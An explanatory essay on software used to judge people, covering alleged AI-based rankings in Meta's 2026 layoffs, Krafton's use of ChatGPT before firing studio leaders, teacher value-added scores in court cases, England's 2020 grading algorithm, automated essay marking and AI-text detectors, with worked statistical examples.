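A worker facing dismissal for a low score can at least dispute the score. She can say that her scanner broke, and if her employer believes her, she keeps her job and nobody else loses one. In a mass layoff, the employer decides how many jobs to cut and then compares workers, so taking one name off the list usually puts another on it. Workers may get no warnings beforehand and may not know they were ranked.

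Missing data are especially harmful in a ranking. Suppose an employer compares two engineers by the tasks they completed in a year. Anna completes ten a month but spends four months on medical leave, so she finishes with 80. Ben completes eight a month all year and finishes with 96. Anna ranks below Ben although she works faster. Dividing each total by months worked would correct this, but only if someone notices the leave and is allowed to adjust the figure.

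Twenty-six Meta employees filed a federal lawsuit in California on 13 July 2026, after the company announced cuts of close to 8,000 jobs, about 10% of its workforce. According to IBTimes UK's *'AI Decided Who Got Fired'* (2026), they claim that Meta scored and ranked staff using several internal AI systems, along with data on keystrokes and other activity. The inputs allegedly included performance ratings, output and the amount of AI processing each employee used. The plaintiffs argue that someone on medical or family leave can't build up such figures, in a passage quoted by Mint's *Meta Workers Accuse It of Using AI to Conduct Discriminatory Layoffs*.

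Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* describes a scientist who learned of her layoff two days before giving birth, and an engineer who says he received a lower rating because he took time off for an injury. Managers often set performance ratings, so a ranking can reflect a manager's unfair judgement as well as a gap in the activity data. The plaintiffs nevertheless claim that Meta did not draw up the layoff list "through the considered judgment of managers who knew the work".

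Meta replies that the claims are baseless and that people, not AI, made the decisions. It could also argue that managers tend to protect their own teams, so only a common measure can compare staff across a large company. But a manager who signs off a ranked list makes a decision only in the sense that a recruiter does when reading just the top of one. Evidence about what Meta's managers saw and how often they changed the list would help to settle the dispute.

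The court has not yet examined that evidence. On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs because the plaintiffs had not shown the irreversible harm that an emergency order requires. Outlook Business' *Meta To Proceed With Layoffs Despite AI Bias Claims* (2026) reports that he did not rule on the claims and might reconsider if he learned more about "whether and how AI was used". He treated four employees on company-sponsored visas differently because they could lose their immigration status, which later payment could not restore. Meta had until 23 July to explain why it had chosen each of them, according to Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs*.

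### Managers who ask a chatbot

A manager can also ask a general-purpose chatbot about a dismissal without using any monitoring system. Surveys are a poor guide to how often this happens. The OECD's figure for software that sanctions poor performance, for example, covers many kinds of tools. People outside the company are also unlikely to learn of a private chatbot conversation unless a lawsuit reveals it.

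Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive in control, and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for narrowly defined reasons such as intentional dishonesty. As the studio prepared to release its game *Subnautica 2*, its forecasts showed that Krafton would owe the extra payment.

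Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought he had made a bad deal. His lawyers warned him that firing the studio's leaders could lead to a lawsuit. Singharia's *Krafton CEO uses ChatGPT to dodge $250 million bonus payout* quotes the Delaware judge, Lori Will, as saying that Kim then "consulted an artificial intelligence chatbot to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy". ChatGPT at first responded that the bonus payout would be difficult to cancel. According to Eastern Eye's *Court finds Krafton used ChatGPT to remove studio heads*, it later suggested an internal team to renegotiate the deal or take over the studio, and Judge Will found that Krafton followed most of its recommendations over the next month.

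Krafton fired all three leaders, claiming they had not spent enough time at work. After a trial, the court ruled in March 2026 that Krafton had no valid cause, reinstated the chief executive, Ted Gill, and gave the studio more time to earn the payment. Krafton disagreed with the ruling, and the two sides settled in July, when Gill stepped down again and the developers received larger bonuses (Wilson, 2026, *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*).

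These are court findings after a trial, so they carry more weight than the allegations against Meta. But the software was used differently here, because ChatGPT did not score the three leaders or pick them out. Kim already wanted to avoid the payment, and he kept using the chatbot after its first answer matched his lawyers' view. That looks more like seeking support for a plan than trusting a machine too much.

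Krafton also knew why the founders were working less, which is context that monitoring software usually lacks. One founder, Charlie Cleveland, had taken extended leave for burnout with the company's support, according to National Law Review's *From Chatbot to Chancery* (2026). Both founders had moved into reduced, advisory roles while a new team developed the game. Krafton still gave their working time as the reason for firing them.

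## How test-score models judged teachers

Schools can't directly count what a teacher adds to pupils' knowledge, so many American school districts have tried to estimate it from test results. They used value-added scores, which are estimates of a teacher's effect on pupils' test results after allowing for their earlier results. Districts usually combined these scores with ratings from classroom observers, so they had to decide which would count for more when the two disagreed.

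### From pupils' tests to a teacher's score

The model predicts each pupil's test score from her earlier scores, using the results of other pupils with similar records. Suppose it predicts that a girl will score 0.3 standard deviations above average, but she scores only 0.1 above, a shortfall of 0.2. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average.) The model averages these differences over the class. It then shrinks the result towards zero, the score of an average teacher, because part of it is luck, such as one pupil sleeping badly before the test or another guessing well.

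In symbols, for a class of n pupils:

D = sum of (actual score − predicted score) / n

V = D × T² / (T² + E²/n)

D is the average difference for the class, and V is the teacher's value-added score. T is the standard deviation of true teacher effects, and E is the standard deviation of the noise in one pupil's result. The fraction that multiplies D is the reliability, the share of the variation in class averages that comes from real differences between teachers. Most real models estimate the predictions and the teachers' effects together, as the American Statistical Association explains in its *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014). Their logic is much the same.

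In an invented district, every class has 25 pupils, the noise in one pupil's result is 0.6 and true teacher effects have a spread of 0.15. The standard error of a class average, its typical error from noise, is 0.6/√25, or 0.12. The reliability is 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.12²), or about 0.61. A teacher's score is her class's average result multiplied by the reliability, so an average shortfall of 0.20 gives her about −0.12. With only ten pupils, the reliability would drop to 0.38 and the same shortfall would give her about −0.08.

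A reliability of 0.61 is respectable but leaves a lot of room for error near a dismissal cut-off. Suppose the district has 1,000 teachers and dismisses the 50 with the lowest scores. If effects and noise both follow bell curves, the cut-off falls at a class average of about −0.32. A teacher at the cut-off probably has a true effect of about −0.2, with a plausible range of −0.38 to −0.01. She is almost certainly below average, but the chance that she is truly among the 50 weakest teachers is less than 30%.

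Of the 50 teachers dismissed, only about 24 would belong among the weakest 50. The other 26 would be false positives, teachers the model wrongly placed in that group. An equal number who do belong there would keep their jobs (false negatives). Three years of data would raise the reliability to about 0.82, but only if the errors are random. A longer record doesn't remove an error that keeps recurring, as with the packer's unreliable scanner.

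### Sarah Wysocki and IMPACT

Washington, D.C., introduced a teacher evaluation system called IMPACT in the 2009–10 school year. The city school system's *IMPACT Group1 Guidebook* (2010) sets out the next year's rules for teachers with value-added scores. A teacher's own value-added score made up 50% of her result, classroom observation 35%, her contribution to the school community 10%, and the school's overall value-added score 5%. On an invented scale from 1 to 4, a fall from 3 to 1 in her value-added score would lower her overall result by a full point, while a rise from 3 to 4 in her observation rating would raise it by only 0.35.

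Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, had excellent observation ratings and praise from colleagues and parents, but the district fired her because of a low value-added score. *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense* (Loewus, 2012) relays the Washington Post's account of the case. More than half of Wysocki's pupils came from a school under investigation for an unusual number of erasures on its tests. Wysocki said that some pupils who had received advanced scores the year before arrived unable to read.

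If somebody had corrected those pupils' earlier answers, the model's predictions for them would have been too high, and the shortfall would have counted against Wysocki. Suppose the predictions for 13 of 25 pupils were 0.4 standard deviations too high. The class's average score relative to prediction would fall by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is more than the spread of teacher effects in the invented district. Shrinkage wouldn't fix this, because the formula treats the error as part of the teacher's effect.

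Nobody has established that this happened to Wysocki. In July 2011 a district spokesman said officials had confirmed cheating in only one case (Education Week, 2011). He also said that when teachers appealed, an independent committee reviewed the evidence and the chancellor made the decision. Wysocki appealed and lost. Jason Kamras, who created IMPACT, called such a gap between scores and observations "quite rare" and said it didn't necessarily mean anything had gone wrong. A teacher can indeed give impressive lessons from which pupils learn little. But the district could have tested Wysocki's explanation by recalculating her score without the pupils from the suspect school, or by checking how well those pupils could read when they arrived.

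The observers' judgement counted towards the final decision, but weights fixed beforehand limited its influence. It is hard to say how many other teachers lost their jobs this way. The district fired 288 people on IMPACT results in July 2011, according to The Washington Times (2011), but only about 12% of its teachers received value-added scores.

A later mistake was easier to prove. Mathematica Policy Research, the firm that calculated the scores, got about one in ten of them wrong for the 2012–13 school year. Ujifusa (2014) reports in *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* that 22 teachers received ratings that were too low and 22 received ratings that were too high. The district fired one teacher because of the errors and then tried to reinstate them. Teachers need some way to discover wrong scores, and this became the main issue in Houston.

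### A score that Houston's teachers could not check

Houston's school district used a model called EVAAS, owned by the software company SAS. The district divided each teacher's estimate by its standard error and gave the lowest of five ratings to anyone below −2. In the invented district, a teacher would get that rating if their class average was below −0.24. An average teacher would get it by bad luck about 2% of the time, and a teacher whose true effect was exactly −0.24 would get it half the time.

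Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. In 2012 the district set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of teachers it rated ineffective, but only 20% to 25% of them left in each of the next few years. The district said it dismissed nobody on value-added scores alone, but the United States District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), found that the record indicated otherwise.

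The teachers' union and individual teachers had sued the district, which asked for summary judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. Judge Stephen Smith denied the request on one of the four claims, which concerned procedural due process. Under this constitutional requirement, a public employer must give a teacher a fair chance to show that its reason for dismissing her is mistaken.

The district admitted that it did not verify SAS's calculations and that teachers could not reproduce them. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce them either, even with much better access to the code. The district would not promptly correct an error in one teacher's score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone and other teachers' scores might change. Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory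 samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves, and Smith agreed with the teachers that the same principle applied to their scores.

SAS could keep its trade secrets, but Smith wrote that if secret algorithms prevented a fair process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) make the related moral argument that a dismissed teacher has a claim to understand the score even if it is accurate.

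By "accuracy", Smith meant only that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. The district won on the separate question of whether the method identified good teachers, because the Constitution required only that officials could rationally believe the scores would help them employ effective teachers. Smith held that governments may use "blunt tools" for such purposes. A federal court in Tennessee had upheld the use of school-wide scores to judge teachers whose own subjects had no state test. Smith also rejected the claims that the system was too vague and that it denied teachers equal protection.

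The court's refusal of summary judgment meant the remaining claim could go to trial. The two sides settled in October 2017, so no court made a final finding that Houston had violated anyone's rights. The district paid $237,000 in legal costs. It agreed to stop using the system, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The AFT, the teachers' national union, describes the terms more cautiously, as a restriction on value-added measures and a panel of staff and managers to advise on appraisals. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

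### Whether principals matched their ratings to the scores

The Houston teachers also alleged that the district required supervisors to adjust their classroom ratings to match the value-added scores. If so, the scores counted twice and the ratings were no longer independent judgements. The district denied having such a policy. Smith found a genuine dispute of fact but didn't need to resolve it, because he thought the equal protection claim failed either way. The parties then settled, leaving the allegation unproven.

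The evidence about incentives is firmer. Houston evaluated principals partly on whether the district met its goal of removing low-scoring teachers. Praising such a teacher's lessons would have made her harder to remove, so principals had a reason to rate lessons in line with the scores even if nobody told them to. This evidence doesn't show how many principals did so.

Agreement between ratings and scores wouldn't prove that the scores influenced the ratings, because good teachers should tend to do well on both. A better test would compare ratings from principals who had seen the scores with ratings from observers who hadn't. In Washington, teachers received their value-added scores only after the school year ended, so observers would have found it difficult to copy that year's scores, though they could have known about earlier ones.

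### Lederman v. King

Sheri Lederman taught fourth grade in Great Neck, New York. Her principal and superintendent both called her pupils' results evidence of "extraordinarily effective teaching", but the state gave her 1 point out of 20 for 2013–14 and rated her "Ineffective". It had given her 14 points the year before. She had no administrative appeal, so she went to court.

New York's model ranked each pupil's progress against that of pupils with similar past scores and combined those rankings into a score for the teacher. Education Week (2016) pointed out that this was not strictly a value-added model. Teachers with strong pupils face a difficulty under either method, because pupils already near the top of the test have little room to improve. Lederman gave the example of a pupil with a top score in third-grade maths who got 64 questions right and two wrong the next year. The model gave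 this result a growth score of 27 out of 100.

The state replied that she was confusing high achievement with growth. It said that 26 of her 32 pupils had done worse than similar pupils elsewhere. It also compared her with the 100 teachers whose pupils had the most similar past scores. Of these, 15 fell into the bottom two categories, compared with 16% of teachers statewide, which gives little support to the idea that the model was biased against teachers like her. The judge found that the comparison lacked enough detail to be useful.

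On 10 May 2016, in *Matter of Lederman v King*, Judge Roger McDonough set aside Lederman's score and rating as "arbitrary and capricious". He relied on evidence that such models are biased against teachers with very strong or very weak pupils, on her small class, and on the fact that strong pupils could not show as much growth. The state had also failed to explain why her score fell from 14 to 1 when her pupils' results were similar in both years. He found it most telling that the state fixed the share of teachers in each category in advance, so it would rate 7% of teachers ineffective even if every pupil in New York improved.

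McDonough cancelled Lederman's result for a single year. He declined to rule on the model as a whole because that part of the case was moot: the state had already suspended the model's use in employment decisions for four years and introduced an appeal. Lederman had not lost her job or any pay, and her rating had returned to "Effective" in 2014–15. The case is strong evidence that her score was unstable, but it is not evidence of how often other teachers had the same problem.

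### The dispute over the models' validity

In the best-known warning about these scores, the American Statistical Association says that they have large standard errors even with several years of data, that they usually measure correlation and not causation, and that a different test or model can change a teacher's rank. In most studies, teachers account for between 1% and 14% of the variation in test scores. Teachers can matter even when their share is small. In the invented district they account for about 2% of the variation (0.15 squared), but a teacher one standard deviation above average still raises all 25 pupils' scores by 0.15.

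The economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff are the leading defenders of the models. They linked the school records of more than a million children to later tax records and found that pupils of teachers with high value-added scores were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults. They also found that when teachers changed schools or grades, pupils' results changed by about as much as the teachers' scores predicted. In their reply to the statisticians, *Discussion of the American Statistical Association's Statement (2014) on Using Value-Added Models* (2014), they accept some of the criticisms but argue that research has largely resolved others.

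The two sides are closer than the court cases suggest. The American Statistical Association (ASA) cites studies that randomly assigned teachers to classes and found that earlier value-added scores predicted the gains of later pupils. The correlations were generally below 0.5, while the invented district would produce about 0.61, so its assumptions may be generous. One of the Houston teachers' own experts agreed that EVAAS scores correlate with teachers' effects on test results. The Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* rejects the claim that the ASA opposed all use of the scores. The AERA, the main American association of education researchers, went further than the ASA in November 2015 and cautioned against using them for high-stakes decisions about teachers.

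Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a school district should do with imperfect information. The 50 teachers dismissed in the invented district have an average true effect of about −0.24, even though 26 of them don't belong among the weakest 50. If the district could replace them with average teachers, their pupils would gain substantially. Chetty and his colleagues estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would add about $250,000 to a class's lifetime earnings. That is a serious argument for using the scores, but it concerns the average result of a policy, and a principal can't use it to determine whether the model is wrong about a particular teacher.

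Some evidence also supports IMPACT itself. In 2013 Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers just above and just below the score under which they faced the threat of dismissal. Teachers just below it were more likely to leave voluntarily, and those who stayed improved more. The study supports the system as a whole, including its observations and feedback, but not value-added scores in particular, which most teachers didn't have. It also measured improvement largely by IMPACT's own ratings. *Fired “Ineffective” Teacher Wins Battle with DC Public Schools*, a critic's post from the National Education Policy Center, contrasts the study with an arbitrator's ruling for a dismissed teacher. The two are compatible, because a system can improve teaching on average and still treat some teachers wrongly.

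The scores may also become less accurate once jobs depend on them. The statisticians note that the studies supporting the models took place where little was at stake. Teachers whose jobs depend on test results have more reason to drill pupils for the test or, in the worst case, to change their answers. The pupils' next teacher would then be judged against predictions that are too high, as Wysocki believed she had been.

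### How far states still use the scores

In 2009, 15 states linked teacher evaluations to pupils' results. By 2015, 42 states and the District of Columbia required evaluations to consider pupils' growth and achievement (Education Week, 2015). The federal government had encouraged this by making such evaluations a condition of waivers from an earlier education law. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 removed that pressure (Education Week, 2019). An official in North Carolina said teachers were too worried about being fired to use the data to improve.

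Ten states and the District of Columbia had dropped their requirement by 2019, while two states had added one (listed in THE Journal's *State Rules on Teacher Evals Reverting to Pre-ESSA Status Quo*, 2019). The National Education Policy Center reports that a court had barred New Mexico, one of the ten, from imposing consequences on teachers until it could show that its system was reliable and fair.

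The National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), which favours stricter evaluation, now counts 21 states and the District of Columbia that do not require pupil growth in teacher evaluations. The other 29 states do, but "growth" can include simpler measures than a value-added score. In 27 states, districts design their own evaluation systems within state criteria, according to NCTQ's *State of the States 2022* (2022). Value-added models, including EVAAS, remain in use, as Mills (2025) reports in *Student Growth Models*. But states also use growth models to judge schools and to find pupils who need help, and in those uses a wrong score is less likely to lead to a teacher losing her job.

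## How software sets exam grades and marks essays

A value-added score rates a teacher by comparing pupils' results with predicted ones. In the summer of 2020, England gave pupils predicted results as their actual grades. The government had cancelled exams because of the coronavirus pandemic, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to award A levels, the main qualifications English universities use to choose among 18-year-olds. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method in enough detail to follow one pupil through it.

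For each subject, teachers estimated the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in the exam and ranked her against everyone else at the school taking the subject. Ofqual wanted the ranking because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades. For larger groups, the model used the ranking but not the estimated grades.

### How the model set a grade

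The model started with the school's A-level results in the subject, usually over the previous three years. It then allowed for differences between this year's pupils and earlier ones, using their results in GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at 16. A national table showed how pupils with similar GCSE results had gone on to do in the subject. For each grade, the calculation was:

P = C + r × (Q − H)

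C is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade or better. Q is the share the national table predicts for this year's pupils, and H is the share it predicts for the past pupils. The value r is the proportion of pupils with GCSE results on record, among either past pupils or this year's, whichever is lower. P is the share of this year's pupils who should get that grade or better. The exam boards gave out grades in the order of the teachers' ranking until they had matched P as closely as possible.

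An imaginary school has 20 pupils taking A-level history. Over the previous three years it entered 60, of whom six got an A*, the top grade, and three failed. This year's pupils have similar GCSE results to their predecessors, so the model predicts the same proportions, which means two A*s and one fail. The teacher thinks that three pupils are outstanding and that everyone will pass. She gives all three an A*, but she has to rank them and puts Amira third. Amira gets an A, and the pupil ranked 20th fails. The teacher could have submitted ten A*s or none without changing either result.

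Outstanding GCSE results would have helped Amira only a little. In the example table in Ofqual's report, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth at GCSE get an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth. If Amira is in the top tenth and replaces a pupil from the fifth, the school's predicted number of A*s rises from 2.0 to about 2.4, which rounds down to two. The school would need two such pupils to get a third A*.

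Finally, the exam boards set national grade boundaries, which could change the grades of pupils very close to a boundary. In a normal year senior examiners read scripts at this stage, but in 2020 there were none. The people who knew Amira's work could not override her grade before she received it.

### Small groups and the schools that gained

Ofqual treated small groups differently because a few past results are a poor guide to how a few current pupils will do. It measured a group's size by the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low, of this year's entry and the total for the earlier years. Amira's school, with 20 and 60, scores 30. Above 15, the model alone determined how many pupils got each grade. Below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual mixed the two, so a school with five pupils this year and 15 earlier ones would score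 7.5, and the teachers' grades would have a weight of 75%. If Amira's school had entered only four pupils this year and six before, it would have scored 4.8 and she would have got her A*.

Teachers' grades were generally higher than the model's, so subjects with small groups did well. In Latin, 72% of schools were below the lower limit for group size, and the share of pupils with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In maths, 9% of schools were below the limit and the difference was 0.4 points.

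The gains also varied by type of school:

| Type of school or college | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 (model) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies (state schools outside council control) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

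The small-group rule may have favoured private schools, because they tend to teach smaller groups, but Ofqual reported group sizes by subject and not by type of school. Ofqual also said that results for different types of school change by different amounts in any year, and it found no evidence in its equality analysis that the process had introduced bias. Relative to their own 2019 results, comprehensives gained about 10%, compared with 11% for private schools. The difference was clearer for colleges, which often enter groups too large for the rule to help and gained almost nothing.

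### Inflated grades and the withdrawal

Ofqual had good reason not to accept the teachers' grades unchanged. It calculated that they would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day.

In predictions like these, teachers can honestly give each pupil their most likely grade and still give too many high grades overall. If ten pupils each have a 60% chance of an A*, that is the most likely grade for all of them, but only about six would get it in an exam. Some schools also predicted more optimistically than others, so accepting every grade would have penalised pupils whose teachers were strict. The model could correct the total, but its data didn't show which four of the ten would have fallen short, so it removed A*s from the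 lowest-ranked pupils.

Ofqual tested the model on results from 2019. At schools with at least ten entries in a subject, more than 90% of its predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But Ofqual assumed in these tests that schools had ranked their pupils correctly, which teachers could not guarantee. A pupil can also lose a university place because of a one-grade error.

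The model lowered about 281,000 (39.1%) of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted, roughly 25,000 of them by two or more grades. It left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%.

Pupils received these results on 13 August, and many protested. The decision to award teachers' grades instead was made four days later, according to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Pupils kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Amira would have got her A*, and the pupil ranked last would have passed. The reversal also brought back the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent, and slightly more, because nobody lost a grade that the model had raised.

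### How software learns to mark an essay

Unlike the 2020 model, which used none of Amira's work, essay-scoring software at least processes what the pupil wrote. It also makes written questions affordable. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that Texas redesigned its state tests, known as STAAR, to include six to seven times as many open-ended questions. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year, once software did most of the marking.

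The software learns from a few thousand answers to a question that people have already scored. It measures features of each answer, such as spelling, grammar, sentence variety, paragraphing and meaning, and weights them to match the human scores as closely as possible. Other systems use a large language model. Developers can train the model on marked essays or just give it the marking guide and the essay to be marked. Software trained on human marks also reproduces the markers' habits, such as rewarding long essays, as a hiring tool does when it is trained on recruiters' past choices.

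In spring 2024 the Texas engine scored nearly 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* explains which of them also went to a person, whose score then replaced the engine's:

- a random sample of about 10%, to check the engine
- answers with unusual vocabulary or an odd pattern of scores
- answers on which the engine had low confidence, meaning that a second model, trained to predict when the engine would match a human scorer, put them in the bottom tenth.

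People decided the final score for about 28% of answers. They marked without seeing the engine's score, so their judgement was independent of it. Human scorers mark all answers in the Spanish version of the tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

Some answers automatically get a zero, and no human reads them. They include essays of eight words or fewer, essays copied mainly from the question or passage, and refusals such as "I don't know". These rules applied to about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of those by third-graders, who are eight or nine years old. Most of these zeros are probably fair, and a teacher who sees the essay can easily check them, but the agency's accuracy statistics leave these answers out.

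### Why good agreement can hide bad marks

The simplest test of an engine is how often its score exactly matches a person's. Testing companies also use quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a large disagreement as much worse than a small one:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two scores) / (average squared gap if the scores were paired at random)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Texas requires a kappa of at least 0.70 for essays. The engine reached 0.88 for the ideas in sixth-grade essays, scored from 0 to 6. The average squared gap between paired scores was roughly 1.2, compared with 9.6 if the scores were paired at random.

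The engine matched the human score exactly on only 52% of those essays, and it was off by two or more points on 13%. Kappa is still high because the essays vary so much in quality that scores paired at random would agree far less. When two people marked the same sixth-grade essays on the 0 to 3 scale each scorer uses, they gave the same mark 63% of the time. The two models inside the engine matched a person 64% and 68% of the time, so by this measure the engine did at least as well as another human.

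An engine can still fail on a particular group of essays without much effect on its average. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pupils answer in an unusual way, perhaps as a dialogue or a satire. The engine comes within a point of the human score on 95% of the ordinary essays but only 30% of the unusual ones. Its overall rate is 94.4%, barely below the 95% for ordinary essays alone. A random check of 10% of all the essays would include about ten unusual ones, too few to attract much notice.

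The rule that sends low-confidence answers to people should catch some of the essays that the engine scores wrongly. The Texas agency found that its engine did poorly on the answers it sent to people, which suggests that the rule picks out hard cases. But the rule can't catch an essay that the engine scores wrongly with high confidence. For example, a satire with short, blunt sentences may have the same features as the thousands of weak essays the engine has processed, so the engine may give it a low score with high confidence.

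### Disputed zeros in Texas

Texas introduced this system for its December 2023 tests, and the number of zeros caused alarm. Defender Network reports that about one in four high-school pupils scored zero for their writing in spring 2023, before automated scoring. In December, about 70% scored zero in the first of two English courses and about 80% in the second. The comparison is rough, because many pupils who take the December tests are retaking them, and half of the retakers had already scored zero that spring.

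The superintendents of the Dallas and Lewisville school districts questioned the results, according to the Dallas Observer. State officials blamed a change in the marking guide and said there did not appear to be a problem with the grading. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from ESC Region 13, a regional body that supports Texas schools, says the zeros were correct because pupils went off topic or did not answer the question.

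The spring 2024 figures give the state some support. In the random sample of high-school essays, the engine's average scores for ideas were slightly higher than the human scorers' averages, at 2.56 against 2.47 in one course and 2.91 against 2.80 in the other. If the engine were generally too harsh, its averages would have been lower. But this was a later test with a retrained engine, and averages can't show whether a particular zero was right.

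A district can ask for a person to rescore an answer, for a fee that the state waives if the score changes. This gives pupils a real chance of having a person overrule the software, but only if someone looks at the essay, suspects a mistake and is willing to risk the fee.

### How a teacher found the Massachusetts error

In 2025, a technical fault caused software to give the wrong score to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays (about 0.2%) in Massachusetts's MCAS tests, Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports. The state education department said the problem affected an average of one or two pupils in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

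A teacher in Lowell noticed odd scores in mid-July, when districts had preliminary results and could still report mistakes. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked three of the essays. One was off by one point and another by two, and she raised the third from 0 to 6 out of 7. The testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated, rescored the affected essays and checked random batches of others. It had fixed the problem by early August, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. ClassCloud, an education software company, says in its newsletter that Crocker-Roberge read nearly 1,000 essays and found that the software had deducted points from pupils who quoted the passage without quotation marks.

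In *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, Kang objects that people look at only 10% of pupils' work in these tests. If that 10% was a random sample, it would have included about 140 wrongly scored essays among 75,000. So few errors would barely change the overall agreement rate, and each could pass for an ordinary difference of opinion between markers. The Lowell teacher had far fewer essays to look at and knew what her pupils could do.

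### Whether AI may mark alone

Ofqual told exam boards in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of pupils' work in England's national qualifications would not comply with its rules. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the largest exam boards, similarly lets teachers use an AI tool to help them mark coursework, but they can't leave the marking to it, and they remain responsible for the result.

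In New Jersey, software alone scored about 90% of essays in the state's main tests and exit exams in a recent year, according to a state official cited by ClassCloud. In Texas, most essays are also scored without a human reader.

Language models make it more tempting to let software mark alone, because they can mark a new question without thousands of scored examples. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes* (2025), Wu, Saraf and colleagues asked language models to score pupils' written science answers and state their criteria. The models' criteria differed noticeably from those of human markers. The models often took shortcuts, such as giving credit for the right terms, instead of following the reasoning that the question was meant to test. Giving them a detailed human marking guide made their scores more accurate.

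Newer models have overtaken the ones in the study, so it probably understates what the best systems can now do. The study still gives exam bodies a reason to test a model on their own questions and to include strange answers on purpose, because a random sample will contain few of them.

### Predicting who will drop out

Some schools also use early-warning systems to estimate, years ahead, how likely each pupil is to leave school without graduating. The estimates are typically based on attendance, test results and disciplinary records. They are meant to get pupils help, whereas cheating detectors are used to accuse them. A false positive is a pupil the system flags who would have graduated anyway, and a false negative is one it misses who then drops out.

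Wisconsin has run such a system across the state for more than a decade. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues analysed nearly ten years of its data. The system sorted pupils by risk accurately. To test whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the score at which the label changed. These pupils were nearly identical, so any difference in graduation should have come from the label. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that the warnings had no benefit.

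The researchers also questioned whether schools need individual scores. In Wisconsin, a pupil's risk of dropping out depends heavily on which school and district she attends. They argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently by supporting pupils in schools and districts with low graduation rates. This would avoid labelling a 12-year-old as a likely dropout. However, a struggling pupil at a school where nearly everyone graduates would get less help and would have to rely on a teacher noticing.

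## How software accuses students of cheating

Software that looks for cheating can flag an innocent student (called a false positive here) and start a disciplinary case against her, whereas a mistaken flag from an early-warning system usually leads to no more than an unneeded offer of help. The two main kinds of cheating-detection software are AI-text detectors, which examine a finished essay, and remote exam monitoring, which records a student while she works.

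### What an AI-text detector measures

Plagiarism software finds a passage that matches an existing source, and a lecturer can compare the two. A chatbot's essay usually has no source to match, so a detector has to work from style. Developers train software to distinguish human writing from language models' writing, using examples of both. Some detectors use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each next word. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text often has low perplexity. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, the detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies through the text. Its competitor Pangram is a neural network that doesn't use perplexity.

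Depending on the product, an AI detector's score may be the share of the essay it attributes to AI or its confidence in its label. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector can't provide evidence for its output, so nobody can check the result as they would check a plagiarism match.

Neither kind of score is the probability that this student cheated. That probability also depends on how many students cheat, which the software can't learn from one essay, and on whether the course allowed the help she used.

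### Nine innocent students out of 89

Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay for a course that bans AI writing, and a chatbot wrote 100 of the essays. A detector catches 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 900, it accuses 89 students, nine of whom are innocent. In general:

innocent share = F × (1 − B) / (F × (1 − B) + T × B)

B is the share of essays written by AI, T is the share of those essays that the detector catches, and F is the detector's false-positive rate.

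| AI-written essays per 1,000 | False-positive rate | Students flagged | Innocent among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 89 | 9 (10%) |
| 100 | 4% | 116 | 36 (31%) |
| 10 | 1% | 18 | 10 (55%) |

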